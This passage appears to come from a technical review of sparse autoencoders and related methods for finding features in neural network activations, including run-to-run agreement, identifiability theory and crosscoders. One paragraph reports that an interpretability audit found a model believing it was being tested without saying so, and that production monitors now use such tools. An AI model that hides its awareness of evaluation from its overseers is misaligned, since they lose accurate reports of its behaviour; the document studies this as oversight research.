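Here AbsTopK is the signed selection rule, W(y − b) is the usual encoder reading, and S is an additional learned matrix. If S subtracts the interference between features, repeated rounds gradually correct the readings. In the earlier example of two features with strengths 1 and 0.8, the initial readings are 1.4 and 1.3 because the directions overlap by 0.5. Subtracting half of each reading from the other feature's initial reading gives 0.75 and 0.6, and by the fifth round the estimates are 1.03 and 0.83.

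### Nearly perfect agreement on planted data

In the planted test, 4,096 features had random directions in 768 dimensions, and each activation contained 40 of them, with no noise. Nelson and colleagues measured code overlap by dividing the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either. If each run activates 40 features and 23 are active in both, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40.

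The table gives the squared reconstruction error and the code overlap for each version. Both real models also had 768-entry activations, and their SAEs used the same 4,096 columns and 40 active features. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE | Planted: error | Planted: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
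| Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| Signed, with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| Signed, with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

With the multistep encoder, separate runs agreed on almost every active feature in the planted data. The overlap was still 0.873 in the harder case where the planted directions formed clusters. The signed SAE had already learned a good dictionary with the one-pass encoder. Running orthogonal matching pursuit on its directions raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from that encoder.

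Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 82 million samples with planted features. Barin Pacela and colleagues, whose SAEs had failed on planted features, used at most 100,000, so their results may partly reflect a lack of data. The standard TopK SAE still failed with more data, but the test was unfair to it because planted strengths could be negative. It therefore needed two columns for each of the 4,096 features and had only one. The test was also easy in one respect, because Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 random strengths and kept only the 40 largest in absolute value, which left no weak features to detect.

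### Less agreement on real activations

On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE's overlap of 0.398 means that two runs shared about 23 of their 40 active features. Runs of the signed version shared about 31. The multistep encoder's runs shared only about 22, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. But its codes differed less in total strength between runs than the standard SAE's (a relative difference of 0.297, compared with 0.492), which suggests that many of the features its runs didn't share were weak.

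The overlap penalty reduced agreement between training runs on Pythia-160M but increased it on DINOv2. The multistep encoder had the best reconstruction and the lowest agreement on both models. No modified SAE improved on the standard one in both reconstruction and code overlap for either model.

On Pythia-160M, orthogonal matching pursuit lowered the signed SAE's overlap from 0.631 to 0.398, the opposite of its effect in the planted test. The codes from the two learned encoders therefore agreed more than the codes from a separate sparse search did. Some of that agreement may come from the encoders using the same simple rule to choose features, and the activations alone may not determine the codes.

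Nelson and colleagues think the remaining disagreement comes mostly from difficulties in training, although they accept that the SAEs may also be too small. But if Pythia's activations were sums of 40 directions out of 4,096, the same multistep SAE should have been able to reduce the error to almost nothing, as it did with planted features. Its error was 0.148, so either training failed or the assumptions behind the SAE don't hold at this size.

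### Do the assumptions hold?

A TopK SAE can't test the assumption that few features are active at once, because the researcher chooses how many it activates. If a model uses 100 features for an activation, an SAE limited to 40 still returns a sparse code. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features made runs agree less, so raising the limit is not an easy remedy. Low reconstruction error with few active features would be good evidence of sparsity, but the results for Pythia-160M and DINOv2 don't provide that evidence.

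Paulo and Belrose cite work by Engels and colleagues on features that need more than one direction, and suggest that different runs may split such features differently. Suppose a model represents a quantity as a position on a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle with non-negative strengths, but so can the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. The nearest directions in the two sets have a cosine of 0.5, so they would count as different features under Paulo and Belrose's test. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, both sets have the same average sparsity penalty, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one.

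The circles that language models form for days of the week may not be features of this kind. Seven ordinary features could also lie on a circle if neighbouring days tend to occur in similar contexts and so have similar directions. Each activation would then lie at one of seven points, one for each day. An SAE with a column for each day could represent it with a single active feature, and a sparsity penalty would favour that solution. A plot of the circle looks the same in both cases. But there is other evidence of curved structure in a 2025 paper on the geometry behind a counting task in language models, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

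Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires features to occur in varied combinations, so that for every feature there are two inputs whose codes share that feature and no other. Random planted features meet this condition easily, because two inputs with 40 active features out of 4,096 share 0.4 active features on average. In language, though, every input that contains "short" also contains a word that starts with S, so two inputs with "short" would always share at least two true features.

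The theorem applies this condition to the codes the SAE learns, and feature absorption can make those codes satisfy it. If the column for "short" absorbs the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" column no longer has to be active whenever the "short" column is. Two runs could then meet the condition and agree on an incorrect dictionary. Nelson and colleagues assume the combinations are varied enough but don't measure whether they are. Absorption is probably not the main reason runs disagree, since Paulo and Belrose note that it increases with longer training, while disagreement falls.

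The theorem applies only if the unexplained error is small. For activations of length 1 and 40 active features, the error on every input must be shorter than about 0.007, even if all the other conditions are as favourable as possible. The multistep SAE's squared error of 0.148 on Pythia-160M corresponds to a typical length of 0.38, more than 50 times the limit. Even its squared error of 0.001 on planted data corresponds to a length of about 0.03, so the theorem doesn't cover that success either. The theorem explains what would make SAEs agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for any SAE in the table.

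### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so it makes a useful control. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks and still obtained features with plausible automatic descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results like this with a brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers had shown the fish photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

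Random networks may produce describable features because their inputs already have structure. The same word always enters a network as the same vector, and random weights don't erase the differences between words. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a word even if the network has not learned to use that feature.

A related control keeps the SAE's own directions close to their random starting points. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which these restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. High scores on those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

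Given these controls, a feature's description needs to be compared with what the same method produces on a random network. Agreement between runs needs the same comparison, since separate SAEs might also learn the same features from structure that comes only from the input. The controls don't show that SAE features in trained models are meaningless.

### Causal tests and false discoveries

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's output. Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2-small and found a closely matching direction for seven. One of the seven was never active when its concept was present, so switching it off had no effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common this is. A few directions were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so the closest direction can be a poor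 guide to what a feature represents.

In Bal's planted network, different interventions on the same column can have different effects. If a column matches one of two opposite features, switching it off doesn't affect the other feature, but subtracting the column's direction from the activation makes the other feature stronger. A researcher could therefore use the column to steer the model towards a feature that the column can't detect.

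Testing thousands of features also produces many chance findings. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. Each copy imitates the original's correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label a classifier must predict. The classifier receives both versions, and Enkhbayar keeps a feature only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 per cent.

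Using 4,096 film-review sentences, Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 as relevant to whether a review was positive or negative. The test can't show that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them, because a real feature, such as one for French text, could be unrelated to sentiment. The model may not use every selected feature either, because the labels describe the reviews and not the model's output. The 10 per cent guarantee is only approximate, because the method treats feature strengths as normally distributed, while most strengths in an SAE are exactly zero.

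Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, question whether a learned dictionary is needed at all. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in an early image network. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the corresponding last layer became easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for language models. If they are right, the useful directions inside these layers are already known, because each neuron has its own entry in the activation vector. The vector that runs from layer to layer has no neurons of its own, so it might still need a learned dictionary. Neurons that are easy to describe also need causal tests, as SAE features do.

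### Useful features without a unique dictionary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for many tasks. Someone who wants to detect legal citations needs a feature that responds to them reliably, and can check this on labelled text. Another run might divide the space differently without making the first detector less accurate.

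Nelson and colleagues' results on Pythia-160M support this view. Code overlap ranged from 0.375 to 0.631 across their four SAEs, but accuracy at recovering named concepts stayed between 0.906 and 0.909. The SAE with the highest overlap had the lowest accuracy, though by a negligible margin.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data and also found that SAEs can perform similarly while learning different features. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, and its individual features detected named concepts about as well. Yet only 29 per cent of its features closely matched features in the larger run. With five million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but the share of close matches fell to 2 per cent.

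Researchers can also choose features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the most stable features. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This makes the dictionary less dependent on one seed, but it would preserve any mistake that all the runs share.

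Some safety claims, such as the claim that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, require knowing that the SAE found every relevant feature. An SAE that misses features found by other runs can't support such a claim, even if the features it did find work well as detectors.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators need to find out why models have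 behaved badly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A newer method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a false description could in principle score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors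 based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

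## Known changes to the input as a substitute for known light patterns

Separate SAE runs often disagree about a language model's features, and collecting more activations of the same kind doesn't resolve every ambiguity. A microscopist can take another picture of the same sample, and moving the stripes by known amounts gives enough equations to solve for the overlapping bands. The closest equivalent for a network would be to measure the same code several times, multiplying its feature strengths by different known amounts each time:

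y_m = D(I_m × z)

With D known as well, every measurement would add equations about the same z and no new unknowns.

### Why the direct copy is circular

The multiplication is hard to carry out. Doubling the first entry of an activation doubles a single feature only if that feature's direction is (1, 0, 0, …) and no other feature uses the first entry. To strengthen one feature without changing the others, we need to know the features' directions, which are what we are trying to find.

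In superposition, even knowing the features' directions isn't enough to let us change one feature's strength by itself with a linear operation on the activation. For example, the three directions 120 degrees apart, v₁, v₂ and v₃, add up to zero. A linear operation maps zero to zero, so if it multiplied these directions by a, b and c, then av₁ + bv₂ + cv₃ would also have to be zero, which is true only if a, b and c are equal. To change just one feature, we would have to work out the code first, which would make the experiment unnecessary.

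Light avoids this problem because it multiplies the sample before the lens removes anything. An activation is already a sum when we record it, and no later calculation can add equations. A useful change has to come earlier, in the input. There we know exactly which words we changed, but not which features changed or by how much. The possible substitutes for known light differ in what they hold fixed:

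| Method | Known | Fixed between measurements | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known light, for comparison | The light pattern | The sample and the blur | The sample stays still |
| Paired inputs | Which two activations form a pair | The dictionary and the unedited features | Few features change, in varied combinations |
| Labels or contexts | The context of each input | The mixing | Factors are independent within a context, and contexts differ enough |
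| Several layers or models | Which activations come from the same input | The code | Every layer or model uses that code, and it is sparse |

### What one pair can separate

If two inputs have activations y and y′, then

y′ − y = D(z′ − z)

and any feature with the same strength in both inputs cancels.

In the earlier example, the features with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) always occur together, and activations alone couldn't distinguish them from blends such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Suppose a text activates them at strengths 3 and 5, while other features contribute 4 to the third entry, so the activation is (3, 5, 4). If an edit to the text weakens only the second feature, from 5 to 2, the activation becomes (3, 2, 4). The difference, (0, −3, 0), isolates the second feature's direction, even though both features are active in both texts.

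This works only because we assumed a single feature changed. It also leaves feature 1's direction uncertain, because (1, 0.5, 0) would fit both texts too, with a strength of 3 for that direction in both texts and a strength for feature 2 of 3.5 in one text and 0.5 in the other. A second pair that changed only feature 1 would determine its direction.

Pairs of inputs that differ by a known change help more with learning the dictionary than with inferring the codes, because the difference between their activations constrains only the features that changed. The rest of each code remains as ambiguous as before.

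### Sparse concept shifts

It is hard to write pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one feature. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs in which several unknown concepts can change. Its sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes the difference between the two activations as input. The encoder and decoder are linear, with no ReLU, and training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of concepts that change.

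The method provably recovers the true directions, apart from order and scale, under several conditions. The activations must be linear in the concepts, and the directions of all the concepts that change in any pair must be linearly independent. So in a model with 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 concepts can change across all the pairs. The method therefore avoids superposition instead of separating superposed concepts. For example, if the edits change only the first two of our three directions in a plane, the third cancels in every pair, and a linear map can read the other two changes exactly.

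The changes must also occur in varied combinations, much as classical dictionary learning needs varied supports. For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others. Three concepts that change two at a time, as {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, meet this condition even though no pair changes just one concept. With only two concepts, each must change by itself in some pair, which is why the example above needed a second pair.

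The proof first shows that perfect reconstruction alone determines the true columns only up to an invertible mixture. It then shows that, when the changes are varied enough, any actual mixing increases the average number of non-zero entries. So if the limit on that average equals its true value, only the true directions satisfy it.

The second step also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. Suppose a third of the pairs change language, a third change gender and a third change both, always by 1. The true dictionary, with one column for language and one for gender, needs one active entry for a pair that changes only one of them and two for a pair that changes both. A wrong dictionary, with one column for gender and one for "language and gender together", needs two active entries for a pair that changes only language and one for any other pair. Both dictionaries average 4/3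 active entries per pair, so minimising that average can't distinguish them. One of Joshi and colleagues' test sets has these proportions, though some of its pairs reverse the direction of a change, which would break the tie. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute strengths instead of the number of active entries, which would also favour the true dictionary here if its directions were perpendicular.

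Nobody knows the true average for real text. Joshi and colleagues choose the limit partly by looking for settings where separate training runs give similar results, although those results can all be wrong in the same way.

### How well the shifts recover concepts

Most experiments used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. Four small sets contained pairs of words that differed in language, gender or both, and other pairs came from existing collections of text. The score is a matched correlation of the same kind that Barin Pacela and colleagues used for planted features, but it compares the learned changes with concept labels.

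| Pairs | SSAE | Published SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| English–French and English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE had its largest advantage when the pairs involved two related changes, into French and into German. On Pythia-70M, that advantage over a published SAE almost disappeared (0.71 against 0.70). The probes, which were trained with labels, did better on all four collections of real text, so the method is most useful when there are no labels.

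The word pairs vary only one or two concepts, which is a weak test of a method meant to separate many. In a separate test on the word pairs, SSAEs with one column per changing concept scored about 0.99, but those with more columns scored between 0.70 and 0.76. However, the extra columns made steering (adding a learned direction to an activation to change the output) more accurate.

Steering gives some evidence that the directions carry over to new text. Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and applied it to household objects. The learned direction moved the activations close to those of the French words, while SAE directions did no better than simple baselines.

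### Edits with side effects

The main objection to paired inputs is that an edit rarely changes only what its author intended. For example, Joshi and colleagues pair "nurse" with the French "infirmier". Because "infirmier" is masculine and "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, the translation may change gender as well as language.

Their theorem allows for this because it doesn't require anyone to say which concepts changed. But the method can remove a side effect only if some pairs lack it. If every translation into French also made the word masculine, the method would learn a blend of the two changes. Adding pairs that change only gender would reveal the gender direction, but the French direction would remain uncertain, as feature 1 did above. Determining it would require translations that leave gender unchanged.

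Small side effects on many features are harder to handle. The theorem has no noise term, and every feature that changes counts towards the limit set by the number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can pair texts from a dataset at random, which seems optimistic for varied text. Two unrelated texts with 100 active features each could differ in nearly 200, so the difference would be less sparse than either text's code. A large collection of such pairs could easily change more features than the model has dimensions. Pairs that share most of their content fit the theory much better.

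Repeating an edit in a different setting is a useful check. Klindt and colleagues subtracted an image network's activation for a ball from its activation for a pink ball, then added the difference to its activation for an elephant. The result was roughly the activation for a pink elephant. A side effect specific to changing the ball would probably not carry over to the elephant, but one that accompanies every change to pink would. People have to choose such pairs by hand, which limits the method to concepts they have already thought of.

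### Labels and contexts

Researchers can record the context each input came from, such as its language or source, instead of editing the input. The theory for this comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for hidden factors that vary independently. Ordinary ICA can recover the factors if they mix linearly and their distributions are not normal. If the mixing is nonlinear and unknown, independence alone is not enough to recover them. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) describe a known construction that can make any one of the observed variables look like an independent factor.

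Their solution is to observe an additional variable, such as a class label or the time, that changes how the factors are distributed. The factors must still be independent of one another for each value of this variable.

Suppose activations are a linear sum of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the features' strengths are independent. In one context, both strengths have a variance of 1. Turning both directions by 45 degrees then doesn't change the covariance of the activations, which is the rotation problem that made covariance insufficient for learning a dictionary. In another context, the variances are 4 and 1. The strengths measured along the turned directions now have a covariance of −1.5, so they aren't independent, and we can reject the turned dictionary without using sparsity.

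When n factors are mixed nonlinearly, Hyvärinen and colleagues require at least 2n + 1 contexts that differ in enough ways. The slope and curvature of the logarithm of every factor's probability density give a list of 2n numbers for each context. Subtracting one baseline context's list from the others must leave 2n linearly independent lists at all values of the factors. If the factors are normally distributed and the contexts change only their averages, the curvatures are the same in every context. Half of each list is then zero after the subtraction, so the condition fails however many contexts there are.

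Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extend the theory to noisy measurements and to cases with fewer factors than measurements. They can recover the factors up to a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one and, in some cases, a linear mixing of them all. The guarantee for their training method requires unlimited data, an infinitely flexible model and an optimiser that finds the best possible fit, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out.

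The edit objection matters less here, because a context is allowed to change every factor by an unknown amount. The requirement that factors be independent within each context is a more serious problem. "Christmas" and "December" would probably still tend to occur together within emails and within news articles. The theory also requires at least as many measurements as factors, so it can't separate a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Separating even 4,096 factors would require 8,193 suitable contexts.

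### Reading one input at several layers

A network produces an activation vector at every layer, so a single input already gives several measurements. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, treat these as views of one code:

y_l = D_l z + noise, for layers l = 1, …, L

Their crosscoder is an SAE that encodes all the layers into one shared code and decodes each layer with its own dictionary. A feature can point in different directions at different layers, but it has to be active on the same inputs at every layer.

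Eighteen layers of 512 entries would give 9,216 equations for 1,024 feature strengths, but the later equations may not help separate the features. A network computes each layer from the ones before it, whereas a microscope takes every new picture from the original sample. If two codes produce the same activation at one layer, measuring later layers can't separate them, except through information from other words in the text. For example, if three equally strong features cancel, the next layer receives the same zero as it would with no features active.

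Using activations from several layers may still help in learning the dictionaries. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially. Their crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, because it didn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer. But it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

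### Comparing two models

Crosscoders can also take activations from different models, each of which processes the text from the beginning. This can give a new view of the input, but it is less certain that both models use the same code. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of one model during training to follow how its features develop.

Researchers often compare a base model, trained to predict text, with a chat version trained further to answer users. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sparsity penalty alone can shrink the length of a feature's column in the base dictionary to near zero, which makes the feature seem new in the chat model. For each feature, the penalty is the feature's strength times the sum of its column lengths in the two models.

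Suppose a feature is active at strength 1, and its true column lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the loss is lowest when each length shrinks by 0.25, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The chat column shrinks to 0.75 and the base column to zero, even though the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

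The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. A shared column with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2, the same as the total for two separate columns, one for each model. The loss therefore does not favour the shared column, and the crosscoder can represent one feature as two model-specific ones.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take an apparently chat-only feature and calculate how much of it would best fit the base model's activations. They then divide this amount by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the standard crosscoder failed this kind of test.

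Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active per input, largely removed both artefacts. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalise column length, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the limited active slots instead of one. Minder and colleagues also added features to the base model's activations and ran them through the rest of the chat model. The top half of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific features closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent.

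Features exclusive to one model can still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features tend to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*). The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were easier to understand and included some for refusals and for false statements by the user.

The new method doesn't test the assumption of a shared code. If chat training makes an existing feature respond to different inputs, the crosscoder can't distinguish that change from a new feature. The shared code also misses much of what changed. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in predictions as the part it reconstructed.
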